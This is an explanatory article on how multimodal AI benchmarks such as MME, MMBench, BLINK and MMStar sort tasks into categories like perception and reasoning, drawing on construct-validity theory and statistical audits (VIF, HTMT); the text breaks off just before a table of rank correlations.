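# Task categories in multimodal AI benchmarks: why it is often unclear what they measure, and how cognitive theory could define them

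## What a benchmark category claims to measure

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes images, video or audio as well as text. Most current ones were developed from large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. Typically, a user supplies a photograph and a question, and the model writes a reply. Researchers call these models multimodal large language models (MLLMs), or vision-language models (VLMs) if they handle only images and text. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers and a rule for scoring the replies. Developers use it to compare their models with others and to find what still needs work.

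Early vision benchmarks had little need for categories. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) treats the ImageNet challenge as the start of modern testing in the field. In that challenge, a model gave each photograph one of 1,000 labels, and its score was the share it got right. But users can ask a multimodal model almost anything about a picture, so designers of newer benchmarks write many kinds of questions and sort them under headings such as "perception" or "reasoning", each with its own score. Each heading is a category, and the scheme of categories and sub-categories is a taxonomy.

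### From answers to scores

*MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), one of the first benchmarks of this kind, has two questions for each image, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". A model's score on each task is the percentage of questions it gets right plus the percentage of images on which it gets both questions right, so the maximum is 200. The scores on ten tasks, including counting, colour and the recognition of film posters, add up to a perception score out of 2,000. The scores on another four, including commonsense reasoning and simple arithmetic, add up to a cognition score out of 800.

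Adding up the task scores in this way has odd effects. The counting task has 30 images and the scene task has 200, but each task is worth 200 points, so one counting question affects the perception score nearly seven times as much as one scene question. OpenAI's GPT-4V scored zero on the celebrity task, where random guessing would get half the questions right. A model that merely failed to recognise the faces would have scored higher, so GPT-4V was almost certainly declining to name people. The zero still counted towards its perception total, and it ranked tenth. With the highest celebrity score of any model, about 179, it would have ranked second.

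Other designers average scores across tasks instead of adding them. *SEED-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) ranked models by their average accuracy across twelve tasks, and *MMT-Bench* (Ying, Meng and colleagues, 2024) averaged over 162. The mix of tasks in *MMT-Bench* affects the average a good deal. Google's GeminiProVision scored 61.6% overall, but 55.1% without visual recognition, its strongest area.

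### How the lists grew

Xiong, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning MLLM Benchmark With Human Preferences via Structural Equation Modeling*, counted the categories and tasks of fifteen benchmarks. Three of their counts appear below, next to the benchmark designers' own descriptions.

| Benchmark | Categories | Tasks | The designers' own description |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME (2023) | 4 | 14 | Two headline scores, perception and cognition, over 14 subtasks |
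| SEED-Bench (2023) | 2 | 12 | Spatial understanding (9 tasks) and temporal understanding (3) |
| MMT-Bench (2024) | 32 | 162 | 32 "meta-tasks", divided into 162 subtasks |

The task counts are reliable, but the category counts are less so. MME has four categories only if one splits perception into coarse recognition, fine recognition and reading text, and counts cognition as the fourth. Xiong and colleagues gave SEED-Bench two categories and MMBench, another widely used benchmark, six. In a similar table, Ying and colleagues gave SEED-Bench twelve and MMBench two. Evidently, nobody has settled which level of a taxonomy names abilities.

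This growth does occur within a series. SEED-Bench-2, released a few months after SEED-Bench, has six categories and 27 tasks. But the pattern is less general than Xiong and colleagues suggest, since by their own dates the smaller BLINK (3 categories, 14 tasks) and MMStar (6 categories, 18 tasks) came out after MMT-Bench.

To arrive at MMT-Bench's 32 categories, all the co-authors brainstormed, then removed duplicates and kept what they thought important. They kept a subtask if it examined a basic capability, was hard for current models, and had publicly available test samples. Only the first of these criteria concerns abilities, since the other two are about difficulty and data availability.

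### Why one wrong answer is hard to read

To answer the question "How many apples are there?" by counting, a model has to detect the apples, tell them apart so that each is counted once, and give the right total. Any of these steps can fail, and the score doesn't show which one did.

In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) studied how models miscount. They let nine models place numbered tags on an image, one per object, before answering, and then compared the tags with the objects' true positions. Given a photograph of 25 apples, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite placed 24 tags, all on apples, and answered 24. It had skipped one apple but correctly reported the number of tags it placed. Other errors came from tagging one object twice, tagging a spot with no object on it, or giving a number that did not match the tags.

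Models with the same score can differ a lot in this respect. Without tags, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL-32B (a model from Alibaba) could both count dots reliably up to about seven. When they had to tag, GPT-5 mini left 79 of every 100 objects unmarked but made only 2 duplicate tags, while Qwen3-VL-32B left 31 unmarked and made 30 duplicates. But placing a tag accurately is a separate skill. GPT-5 mini points badly, and its accuracy on dots fell from 48% to 18% when it had to use tags. The tags therefore show how a model counts when it marks objects, which may differ from how it counts at a glance.

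Even the list of steps in a task is a guess about how a responder does the task. *Spatial-IQ* (2026), a benchmark in which models count stacked objects, some of them hidden, divides the task into sub-tasks such as counting the columns and counting the top layer. It also acknowledges that a responder may reach the total without doing any of them.

Older results had the same ambiguity. In *Visual Enumeration is Challenging for Large-scale Generative AI*, Testolin, Hou and Zorzi (2024) showed models up to ten apples, people, butterflies or dots. Two of the models, ViLT and BLIP-2, were right less than 30% of the time and sometimes failed with one or two objects, whereas all nine of Jia and colleagues' models could manage three dots. Testolin and colleagues suggested that the training pictures may have contained too few large groups, or that the models may have perceived the quantity but failed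 to connect it with a number word. The accuracy figures were not enough to tell which explanation was right.

### Constructs, and two ways to miss them

Psychologists call an ability a construct when testers cannot observe it directly and must infer it from performance. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its makers say it measures. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply the idea to language models. In their account, a benchmark has construct validity to the degree that its score is evidence for claims about what the benchmark is supposed to represent.

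Cronbach and Meehl argue that testers must justify what a score measures when no outside criterion or body of content is generally accepted as defining the quality in question. A score for "reading street signs" needs little justification, because the ability is simply the share of a fair sample of street signs that a model reads correctly. But there is no agreed stock of reasoning questions to sample from, so anyone who reports a "reasoning" score should explain what reasoning is and why these questions draw on it.

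The account has to be explicit enough for others to accept or reject it. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two people who both speak of aggressiveness, but one means open assault and the other includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second person that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it does not. Cronbach and Meehl also recommend watching people take the test. If students keep misreading the questions on a mathematics test, a low score no longer shows that they are poor at mathematics. Jia and colleagues use their tags to apply much the same method to a machine.

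*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two ways a test can go wrong. One is that it covers too little of the construct ("construct underrepresentation"). In Jia and colleagues' data, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact count 92% of the time on photographs of 2 to 10 objects, but 51% of the time on photographs of 8 to 80 objects. A "counting" category with only photographs of 2 to 10 objects would make the ability look close to solved.

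Messick's other threat is that scores depend on something besides the construct ("construct-irrelevant variance"). This can make a test too hard, as when poor readers fail a history test because of its long sentences. GPT-4V's zero on celebrities is another example, if the aim was to learn what the model could recognise. It can also make a test too easy. On MME, a model that answers "yes" to everything gets half the questions right and no image fully right, which earns 50 of the 200 points without any of the ability being tested. mPLUG-Owl, an early open model, had exactly that result in counting. Always answering "yes" is one example of a shortcut, a way to get the right answer without using the ability under test. Li and colleagues tried to block another shortcut by removing questions that language models could answer without seeing the image.

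Whether an influence on a score is irrelevant depends on how the test defines what it measures. In Messick's example, skill in explaining mathematical ideas contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of a broader construct that American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power". Without a definition of perception, then, we cannot say whether knowing film stars' names contaminates a perception score or is part of the ability being measured.

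### What a pattern of scores can add

Inspecting answers one by one is slow, so most of the evidence about categories comes from scores. A task score is an indicator, which means it is evidence about the construct, not the construct itself. Suppose a benchmark tests a hundred models on three counting tasks, one with apples, one with dots and one with people in a crowd. If the models that do well with apples also tend to do well with dots and crowds, the tasks have convergent validity, which is agreement among indicators of the same construct.

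A statistician can then estimate a latent factor, an unobserved variable that accounts for what the three sets of scores share. Each task has a loading, usually between -1 and 1, that measures how strongly its scores are related to the factor. Scores on a task with a loading near 1 rise and fall closely with the factor. If the crowd task had a loading near 0, it would be a poor indicator of whatever the apple and dot tasks have in common.

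Factor analysis does not identify what a factor measures, though. Cronbach and Meehl describe an imaginary investigator who finds that vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities all load on one factor, and concludes that the factor is the manipulation of words. But a puzzle with coloured blocks, explained entirely in mime, then loads heavily on the same factor, so the investigator has to reconsider that interpretation.

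Agreement within a category isn't enough either, since the three counting tasks might agree just as well with everything else in the benchmark. Discriminant validity is separation between indicators of different constructs. Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that a new measure needs both convergent and discriminant validity, and that a test can fail because it correlates too highly with tests of something else. One of their examples is a test of "social intelligence" from the 1930s. Three of its parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. Each correlated more strongly, at 0.31 to 0.48, with the part of a general mental alertness test that used a similar kind of task. These correlations gave no support for a separate social ability.

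Campbell and Fiske also argued that every test combines a trait with a method of measuring it, and that shared methods produce correlations just as shared traits do. If all the tasks in one benchmark category use yes-or-no questions and all the tasks in another require free-text answers, scores may correlate more within each category than between them because of the answer format, even if both categories test the same abilities.

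### The charge against intuitive categories

Xiong and colleagues argue that multimodal benchmarks fail on these counts. They say designers group tasks by rules of thumb and leave it unclear which cognitive ability each group is meant to measure. As a result, they argue, categories overlap, so two of them may measure much the same ability. Tasks are also redundant, so one adds little to what the others show. The scores then have little diagnostic use, because a developer with a weak result does not learn what to fix. Xiong and colleagues support these claims with statistical tests of how distinct the categories are, and how much the tasks duplicate one another, in two benchmarks, MMBench and BLINK. They have a stake in this criticism, because the same paper introduces a competing benchmark, GOLD, with categories derived from Jean Piaget's theory of child development.

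Researchers who are not proposing a rival taxonomy also support the complaint that benchmarks have unclear targets. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks, some of which include images. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity. These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement, and agreement between two reviewers of the same paper was moderate. Because the review covered language-model benchmarks in general, the findings make the same problem plausible in multimodal benchmarks but do not prove it.

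Ying and colleagues wanted breadth, and designers can defend a long list of tasks as a rough survey of what people might ask a model to do, which needs no theory of the mind. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, this is a claim to content validity, which requires defining a universe of tasks and sampling from it systematically, and brainstorming is a weak substitute for doing so. The defence also covers the overall score at best. When a designer reports a separate score for "reasoning" and a reader concludes that a model reasons poorly, the reader is treating that score as a measure of a construct.

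The criticisms that benchmark categories are unclear, overlapping, and redundant also need separate evidence. Reading a category's definition is often enough to see that its target is unclear, but showing overlap or redundancy requires model scores. A designer working by intuition may still pick abilities that are distinct, and categories based on a respected theory may be impossible to separate using any set of model scores.

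## Reading a category list for undefined abilities

The first check on a benchmark's categories needs only the paper that introduced them. Take each heading in turn and ask:

1. Do the designers define it, without using the word they are defining?
2. Does it name a mental process (comparing, remembering), a kind of content (charts, faces) or a school subject (geometry)?
3. Which similar-looking questions would not belong to it?
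4. What result would show that a model lacks the ability?

A heading that names content or a school subject, such as "Charts", can be clear without a theory of the mind. But it does not name an ability, and if it is listed with headings that do, a question about a chart may belong in two places. Asking what would not belong under a heading is similar to advice from Bean and colleagues, who suggest that when people disagree about what an ability is, designers can at least say what it is not. For example, repeating memorised answers is not reasoning.

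Some definitions answer these questions well. *MM-THEBench* (2026), which examines the intermediate steps models write before answering, ties each heading to a type of step. A perception step goes from the text or image to a step in the model's thinking, and it fails if the model misidentifies or invents something, or ignores what is visible. A reasoning step goes from an intermediate result to a further step or the final answer, and it fails if the deduction is invalid or unsupported. People who disagreed about a particular step could still use these definitions to identify the point in dispute.

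### Six lists under the four questions

Three of the six lists below, those of MME, SEED-Bench and MMT-Bench, appeared in the previous section. The fourth is from *MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023), a set of about 3,200 multiple-choice questions. *MMBench* defines perception as gathering information from the senses and reasoning as drawing conclusions from that information. It also briefly defines each of the 20 abilities at the bottom of its taxonomy. The six headings in between, such as "attribute reasoning" and "logic reasoning", have no definitions of their own. The main results table compares models on these six headings.

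Other definitions are circular. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), which introduced the MMStar benchmark, describes logical reasoning as drawing conclusions through "a structured approach to logic and reasoning". SEED-Bench's "visual reasoning" category evaluates whether a model can reason from visual information. The way Li and colleagues produced the questions did more to define the category than this description did. They had ChatGPT write the questions for the other image categories and GPT-4 write the reasoning ones, because GPT-4 was better at reasoning, and human annotators then assigned each question to a category.

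MMStar also mixes kinds of heading. Of its six headings, each with 250 questions, coarse perception, fine-grained perception, instance reasoning and logical reasoning sound like processes, while mathematics and "science & technology" are school subjects. A geometry problem could go under mathematics or logical reasoning, and the paper says that the mathematics questions evaluate "logical thinking prowess". SEED-Bench has a different problem. Its "spatial understanding" heading includes questions about the weather, the material of a table and the words on a sign. The nine tasks under that heading all use still images, whereas the three "temporal" tasks use video, so the heading describes the input.

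*BLINK* has the best rule for deciding what does not belong in a category, and anyone can test a question against it. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2024), a different team from MME's, chose 14 "visual perception" tasks that are hard to solve from a detailed written description of the image. They criticise MMBench for asking why a certain hummingbird is called ruby-throated, because the model only has to see that the picture shows a hummingbird, and the rest is language and knowledge. To show how far this problem went, they replaced the images in earlier benchmarks with captions, and GPT-4 still did well.

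Their other rule, that people should be able to answer "within a blink", is looser, because the designers exempt the IQ test, one of the 14 tasks. They also describe the tasks as ranging from pattern matching through "mid-level reasoning" to high-level understanding, so by their own account some of what they call perception is reasoning.

MME reports separate scores for perception and cognition, but the line between them is hard to find. Fu, Chen and colleagues define perception as recognising objects, including their number, position and colour, and cognition as combining what the model perceives with what it knows to deduce a more complex answer. Naming a landmark from a photograph seems to fit the definition of cognition at least as well, since the model has to match a building with a stored name. The designers come close to saying this themselves when they write that recognising film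 posters, celebrities, scenes, landmarks and artworks is "more about testing the knowledge resources" of models. Yet all five tasks count towards the perception score, where they carry 1,000 of the 2,000 points.

It is also unclear what score would show that a model lacks cognition. Two models in the MME results, Lion and WeMM, have almost the same cognition total, about 445 out of 800. Random guessing would earn 75 of the 200 points on each of the four cognition tasks. Lion scored 67.5 on reading computer code and 105 on arithmetic, while WeMM scored 117.5 and 57.5. Each model scored below chance on a task where the other scored above it. A developer who wanted to improve either model's "cognition" could not tell from the total which ability to work on.

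The headings also fail to isolate the part of a model that their names suggest. Liu and colleagues tested several models with the same vision component and the same image training, but different language models. When they replaced the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna with InternLM2-20B, the logic-reasoning score rose from 35.9% to 46.2%, as one might expect, but the coarse-perception score also rose, from 73.1% to 78.3%. Conversely, in MMStar, giving GPT-4V the same pictures at higher resolution raised its instance-reasoning score from 55.2% to 66.6%. A developer therefore can't tell from a low perception or reasoning score alone which part of the model to repair. These results don't prove that perception and reasoning are the same ability, though, because any answer depends on both seeing and language.

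### Five tasks under different headings

The table lists the categories that five of the benchmarks use for five kinds of task. Where a benchmark has no category for a task, the table gives the nearest one, if any.

| Task | MME | SEED-Bench | MMBench | BLINK | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark recognition | Perception | No category | Perception, within "celebrity recognition" | No category | Nearest: celebrity recognition, in fine-grained perception |
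| Reading text in images | Perception; translating the text is cognition | Spatial understanding | Perception; reading charts and code is logic reasoning | No category | Nearest: diagrams and code, in logical reasoning |
| Counting | Perception | Spatial understanding | Perception, within "object localization"; one sample is in relation reasoning | Visual perception | Fine-grained perception |
| Spatial relations | Perception | Spatial understanding | Both perception and reasoning | Visual perception | Location is perception; relations between objects are instance reasoning |
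| IQ-test puzzles | No category | No category | No category | Visual perception | Nearest: code and sequence reasoning, in logical reasoning |

MMT-Bench, from Ying and colleagues, avoids some of these choices by having 32 headings. Counting and text recognition each have their own, and landmarks come under visual recognition. The benchmark can list counting without classifying it as perception or reasoning, which is an advantage if nobody knows which it is.

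Landmarks are the most consistently classified item in the table, but their category is not very informative. MMBench's "celebrity recognition" covers celebrities, landmarks and well-known objects. GPT-4V often declined to name people on MMBench, as it did on MME, and 74% of the MMBench questions it refused were about celebrities. A model could therefore recognize landmarks well and still score low in this category. "Perception" is also not the only possible label, since Xiong and colleagues' benchmark, GOLD, puts landmarks under memory.

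MMBench is inconsistent about counting. It classifies a sample question about how many apples and bananas are in a picture as perception, but one about how many tennis balls are on a racket as reasoning about physical relations. Both questions require a model to work out which objects to count, whether that means telling which fruits are apples or which balls are on the racket. Perhaps the designers considered this step only for the second question.

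Spatial relations are even less clear, because MMBench has two categories for them. "Spatial relationship", under perception, covers the relative positions of objects. "Physical relation", under reasoning, covers three-dimensional spatial relationships and connections between objects. The sample questions don't clarify the boundary. Identifying which country on a map lies north of another counts as perception, while identifying which of two footballers is closer to the ball counts as reasoning, even though the map question looks harder. Two newer benchmarks use a third category, "understanding". *MIBench* (2026) puts spatial relationships in this category, which it places between recognition and reasoning. In *Drone-PUR* (2026), a benchmark of images taken from drones, "understanding" is the stage that assigns semantic and spatial meaning to visual clues.

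MMBench classifies the question "Are the candies in the two jars the same color?" as perception, under "attribute comparison". MMStar lists the comparison of attributes across objects under instance reasoning, which its designers describe as going beyond mere recognition. Because MMStar took some of its questions from MMBench, the same question could count as perception in one benchmark and reasoning in the other.

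That borrowing is also a reason not to give much weight to the headings that benchmarks share. MMStar's designers say they consolidated the categories of existing benchmarks. *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (2025) in turn groups its skills into perception, reasoning and knowledge, and cites MME, MMBench and MMStar as having similar schemes. If many teams had arrived at the same categories independently, that would be some evidence for the categories, but agreement that comes from copying is much weaker evidence.

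### What "reasoning" covers

Of all the headings, "reasoning" covers the most varied tasks. In these benchmarks, it can mean at least the following:

- Recalling a fact about something in the picture. MMBench's "function reasoning" asks what an object is for, and the definition gives the example that a broom is for sweeping the floor.
- Guessing at a situation from everyday knowledge. In a SEED-Bench question, the model should infer that some people are having car trouble.
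- Working out how visible things relate, as in the question about the footballers.
- Reading structured images. MMBench's "logic reasoning" includes asking which fruit most children liked, according to a chart.
- Finding an abstract rule, as in IQ-test puzzles.

A model could be good at one of these and bad at another. For example, it could know what thousands of tools are for but be unable to judge which player is closer to a ball. MME even describes its commonsense reasoning task as one that people can answer instantly, without complex step-by-step reasoning, which is close to how BLINK describes perception.

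The conflict is clearest with the IQ-test puzzles. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the best-known test of this type, the test-taker sees a three-by-three grid of patterns with the last one missing, and has to work out the missing pattern from the rules that run along the rows and columns. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) treats the test as the standard measure of fluid intelligence, which means perceiving relations, reasoning abstractly and solving new problems independently of prior knowledge. MMBench counts saying what a broom is for as reasoning, but under that definition it isn't, because the answer is prior knowledge.

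But even these puzzles need perception, and some need a lot of it. *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2023) explains that most of the difficulty in the original test lies in extracting the relations, and that the patterns are fairly easy to see. Designers of some later tests in the same style deliberately made the perceptual part harder, for example by making people rotate complex three-dimensional objects in their heads. BLINK's IQ test seems to include both types. In one illustration, the task is to choose the picture that ends a sequence, and in another it is to identify the object a shape folds into.

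A model may therefore fail such a puzzle because it misperceived the shapes. *Drone-PUR* cites an earlier benchmark, VisuRiddles, as finding that fine-grained perception, more than reasoning capacity, is the main bottleneck in abstract visual puzzles. One way to investigate this is to present puzzles as text. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* has 140 matrix puzzles as images and another 200 as text, with the patterns written as characters and attributes. A model that solved the text puzzles but failed the image puzzles would probably have a perception problem. The evidence would be stronger if both versions used the same puzzles, since the two sets may differ in difficulty.

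Some users of BLINK do not treat all its tasks as tests of perception. *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (2026) uses six of the 14 tasks to test a method for helping models perceive. It leaves out IQ testing and commonsense compositional reasoning because they "do not directly assess visual perception", although BLINK's designers presented all 14 as perception tasks. *BLINK-Twice* (2025), a benchmark published after BLINK, mentions both reasoning and perception in its subtitle, "A Reasoning Benchmark on Visual Perception".

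Whether counting requires reasoning also depends on what is in the picture. If every apple is in plain view, the model only has to find each one and count it once. In *Spatial-IQ*, the total includes hidden objects that must be there to support the visible ones, so the model has to infer what it can't see, which can fairly be called reasoning. A useful definition would separate these two cases. MMBench labeled its tennis-ball question as reasoning without any such difference to justify the label.

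Psychologists accept broad abilities, and reasoning might turn out to be a single ability that underlies tasks involving charts, footballers and matrices. But a designer who defends the category this way is making a claim about what those tasks share. That claim needs evidence from model scores, which the list of sub-categories doesn't provide.

### How common the problem is

These six benchmarks are influential, but six is a small number. The best evidence on how widespread the problem is comes from Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. For three of the conferences the papers were from 2018 to 2024, and for the other three from 2020 to 2024. A keyword search for benchmarks of language models left 2,189. GPT-4o mini then screened these, and the reviewers checked the 522 that remained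 by hand. On a sample of 50 papers that people had also labelled, the automatic screening had an F1 score of 84%. (F1 combines how many of the right papers a filter finds with how many of its finds are right.)

For each of the 445 papers, one expert answered a fixed set of questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its claims. A second person mapped the answers onto a shorter list of options, and the first expert verified the mapping. Two experts independently reviewed 46 of the papers. Their average agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so small differences between the review's percentages mean little.

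In the review, 22% of papers did not define their target and 47.8% of the definitions given were contested, so about 59% of the benchmarks had either no definition or a contested one. "Contested" here means that the term had many possible definitions or no clear one. The true share could be higher, because Bean and colleagues elsewhere give the 47.8% as a share of all benchmarks. Reasoning was the most common target, at 18.5% of the papers. About 61% of the papers described their target as a composite of several abilities, and the review recommends measuring each of these abilities separately.

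The review covers only some multimodal benchmarks. It included those that combine text with images but excluded any that required audio or video. Its main percentages pool the image benchmarks with a much wider literature on text. Many multimodal benchmarks appear at computer vision conferences, but none of the six conferences specialises in that field. Fu, Hu and colleagues, for example, published BLINK at the European Conference on Computer Vision. Still, the definitions in the six lists above give no reason to think that designers of multimodal benchmarks define abilities any better.

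### When loose headings are good enough

Separate category scores can also be defended as part of a survey of useful work, if people read them only as scores on tasks. A driving test may have sections on parking and motorways, even if parking is not a distinct mental ability. The sections help people find what they care about, and a score for each is more useful than a single total.

MMBench's results suggest that category scores can be useful even when the categories are loosely defined. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj credit its separate scores with revealing trade-offs that a single score often hides. For example, GPT-4V and Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max had nearly the same overall accuracy, 74.3% and 75.4%. Qwen-VL-Max led by 87.2% to 73.8% on fine-grained perception of single objects, partly because GPT-4V refused to name celebrities, while GPT-4V led by 63.6% to 54.9% on logic reasoning. These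 differences would matter to someone choosing between the two models.

The narrow categories seem more useful than the broad ones. Liu and colleagues compared three commercial models with LLaVA-InternLM2-20B, the best of the models trained only on open datasets, and found that the commercial models were ahead on structured images, such as tables and code, and on questions that need outside knowledge. Those questions included recognising celebrities, knowing the physical properties of objects and knowing how species interact. MMBench counts celebrity recognition as perception and the other two as reasoning, so the top-level split would have hidden the pattern.

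Ying and colleagues argue most directly for breadth. They want MMT-Bench to show which tasks current models can already handle, as a guide to commercial use. They also tested whether results on one task help to predict results on another. They retrained a copy of one model on each of the 162 tasks and counted two tasks as close if the model's weights changed in similar ways. Then they checked whether close tasks ranked the 30 models in a similar order. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, average agreement was 0.29 across all pairs of tasks and 0.60 across the closest pairs. So a company with a new task might learn something from the nearest task in the benchmark, even if no one has named an ability. But these predictions use the measured closeness of tasks, not the benchmark's 32 headings.

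The defence works as long as the claims are only about the tasks. Even then, the questions have to be a fair sample of those tasks, and it is often doubtful that they are. MMBench's designers wrote 10 to 20 example questions per ability, and student volunteers collected more like them, mostly from the internet. In Bean and colleagues' review, 12% of benchmarks took all their questions from whatever data was easy to get, and another 27% took some of them that way.

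Undefined categories become a problem when someone uses the scores to describe an ability. In MMT-Bench, for example, Ying and colleagues sorted a sample of wrong answers from three models by cause. Perception errors made up 51% of GPT-4V's mistakes and 76.9% of those of Google's GeminiProVision, and they concluded that GPT-4V was better at perception. But these are shares of each model's errors, so a larger share for other causes leaves a smaller one for perception. GPT-4V had more errors in other groups, with 19% due to "lack of capability" and 6% to refusals. The two models' overall accuracy was almost identical, at 62.0% and 61.6%. GPT-4V may well have better perception, but these percentages don't establish that.

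Designers can label a question with several capabilities instead of one loose heading. *MM-Vet* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), for instance, names six capabilities and tests them in 16 combinations. A simpler option is to name headings after what the questions ask. MMBench's "logic reasoning" has only two parts, one on reading charts, code and similar images and the other on predicting what will happen next. GPT-4V's score of 63.6% means that it answered about that share of those questions correctly in every rotated order of the answer options that the designers tried. To support the larger claim that GPT-4V reasons better than Qwen-VL-Max, the chart questions and the prediction questions would have to measure the same ability, and one that differs from what the perception questions measure. Statistical audits of MMBench and BLINK have since tested whether their categories measure separate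 abilities.

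## Testing with model scores whether categories are distinct

If two categories measure different abilities, some models should do well on one and badly on the other. To check for this, an auditor needs the scores of many models, and goes through five steps:

1. Collect each model's score on every task, with the same prompts and scoring rules.
2. Write down which tasks belong to which category, following the benchmark's own taxonomy.
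3. Estimate each task's loading on its category.
4. Compute each task's variance inflation factor (VIF), which shows how far the task repeats others.
5. Compute the heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) for each pair of categories, which shows whether the scores can tell the two apart.

The first step requires some judgment. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 language models on 56 text benchmarks and had to drop eight of the benchmarks before comparing the rest. On four of them, the best models scored barely higher than the middling ones, so the rankings held little information. On the other four, scores depended too much on whether a model followed the answer format. On one of these, models were instructed to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions asked for a route with two steps, and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

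### How structural equation modelling works

The later steps usually use structural equation modelling (SEM), a family of methods for putting numbers on a diagram of what depends on what. The auditor draws a box for each task and a circle for each category, with arrows to show which tasks go with which category. Another circle can stand for overall ability, with links to all the categories. Only the boxes have data, so a program uses them to estimate the circles and the strength of each arrow. The program fits whatever grouping the auditor draws, even a bad one, so the auditor needs VIF and HTMT as checks.

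Xiong and colleagues use a variant called partial least squares. The program starts by giving all the tasks in a category equal weight and adding up their scores. It then compares this total with the totals of the connected circles, gives more weight to the tasks whose scores vary most closely with those totals, and repeats until the weights settle. A task's loading is its correlation with the final total for its category.

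Because that total includes the task itself, loadings tend to look high when a category has few tasks. In a category with two equally weighted tasks, a correlation of only 0.28 between them gives both a loading of 0.80.

### VIF and HTMT

To find a task's VIF, the auditor predicts its scores from the scores on other tasks. R² is the share of the variation between models that the prediction captures, and

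VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

An R² of 0.5 gives a VIF of 2, and an R² of 0.8 gives a VIF of 5, a common cut-off. The VIF of 13.96 reported below corresponds to an R² of about 0.93, which means the other tasks account for about 93% of the variance in models' scores on that task.

HTMT turns Campbell and Fiske's comparison of correlations into a single number. The statisticians who proposed it in 2015 defined it, for categories A and B, as

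HTMT = (average correlation between A's tasks and B's tasks) / √(average correlation within A × average correlation within B)

Suppose the average correlation is 0.80 among A's tasks, 0.72 among B's tasks, and 0.78 between A's tasks and B's. The square root of 0.80 × 0.72 is about 0.76, so HTMT is 0.78 / 0.76, or about 1.03. HTMT roughly estimates how strongly the two abilities would correlate if task scores had no noise. The estimate can be above 1, though a real correlation can't, and it is here because B's tasks correlate more strongly with A's tasks than with one another. Auditors usually worry when HTMT is above 0.90, or above 0.85 if they are strict.

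Xiong and colleagues print a different formula, which divides by the internal correlation of only one category. In the example, it gives 0.98 or 1.08, depending on which category comes first. But the HTMT values they publish for BLINK are the same in either order, so they probably computed the standard version and misprinted the formula.

HTMT needs only the table of correlations between tasks, so it doesn't depend on the fitted model. But it assumes that all the tasks in a category have the same loading. A later paper, *HTMT2*, notes that this is rarely true and that HTMT is likely to be biased when it isn't. For example, suppose two categories measure exactly the same ability, and each has three tasks with true loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.35. HTMT should be 1, but it is about 1.07. The revised index uses geometric means (for three numbers, the cube root of their product) instead of ordinary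 averages, and gives exactly 1 in this case.

### What the audit of MMBench and BLINK found

Xiong and colleagues applied these tools to the scores of more than 190 models on MMBench and BLINK. They kept the designers' grouping of tasks into MMBench's six categories and BLINK's low, middle and high levels of perception. They also linked overall ability to each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

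Most of MMBench's tasks had loadings above 0.85, but some had very high VIFs, including 6.12 for Attribute Recognition and 13.96 for Image Scene, the highest. BLINK's VIFs were lower, with a maximum of 3.09 for Art Style, but some of its loadings were weak, such as 0.686 for Counting and 0.354 for the IQ Test. Squaring a loading gives the share of a task's variation that it has in common with its category, so the IQ Test has about an eighth of its variation in common with its category.

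Xiong and colleagues present high loadings as MMBench's strength and redundancy as its weakness, but these are largely the same finding. When the tasks in a category correlate strongly, loadings and VIFs both rise. Whether that is good or bad depends on what one thinks a category is.

On one view, the ability exists first and produces the scores, as a fever produces similar readings on several thermometers. Scores on the tasks should then agree, and a high VIF at worst means wasted computing time. On the other view, the category is just a summary of its tasks. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs that need not correlate. For a category of this kind, a high VIF is a fault because one of the parts adds nothing.

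Xiong and colleagues adopt the second view, writing that an ability does not exist before the task scores but emerges when one combines them. This justifies their use of VIF but undermines their use of HTMT, since scores on tasks that merely add up to a category need not correlate. HTMT matters much more than VIF for finding out whether "perception" names an ability, because that question belongs to the first view.

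By that measure, both benchmarks did badly. In MMBench, HTMT was 1.03 between attribute reasoning and cross-instance perception, which covers questions about several objects at once. The definitions already gave reason to suspect that these categories overlap, since MMBench and MMStar classify attribute comparison differently, one as perception and the other as reasoning. In BLINK, HTMT between the middle and high levels was 1.21.

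The IQ Test's low loading is harder to interpret. If most models are guessing, their scores are mostly noise and won't correlate with anything. But the task might also measure a real ability that the rest of its category doesn't, and we can't tell from the loading alone which explanation is right.

### Removing tasks did not separate the categories

Xiong and colleagues then removed tasks with a VIF above 5 or a loading below 0.8, but kept at least two tasks per category even if they missed the thresholds. This left 12 of MMBench's 20 tasks and 8 of BLINK's 14. They compared how the full benchmark, the pruned benchmark and human evaluators ranked the models, separately for the top 50 models and for a weaker group of 50. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means an identical order.

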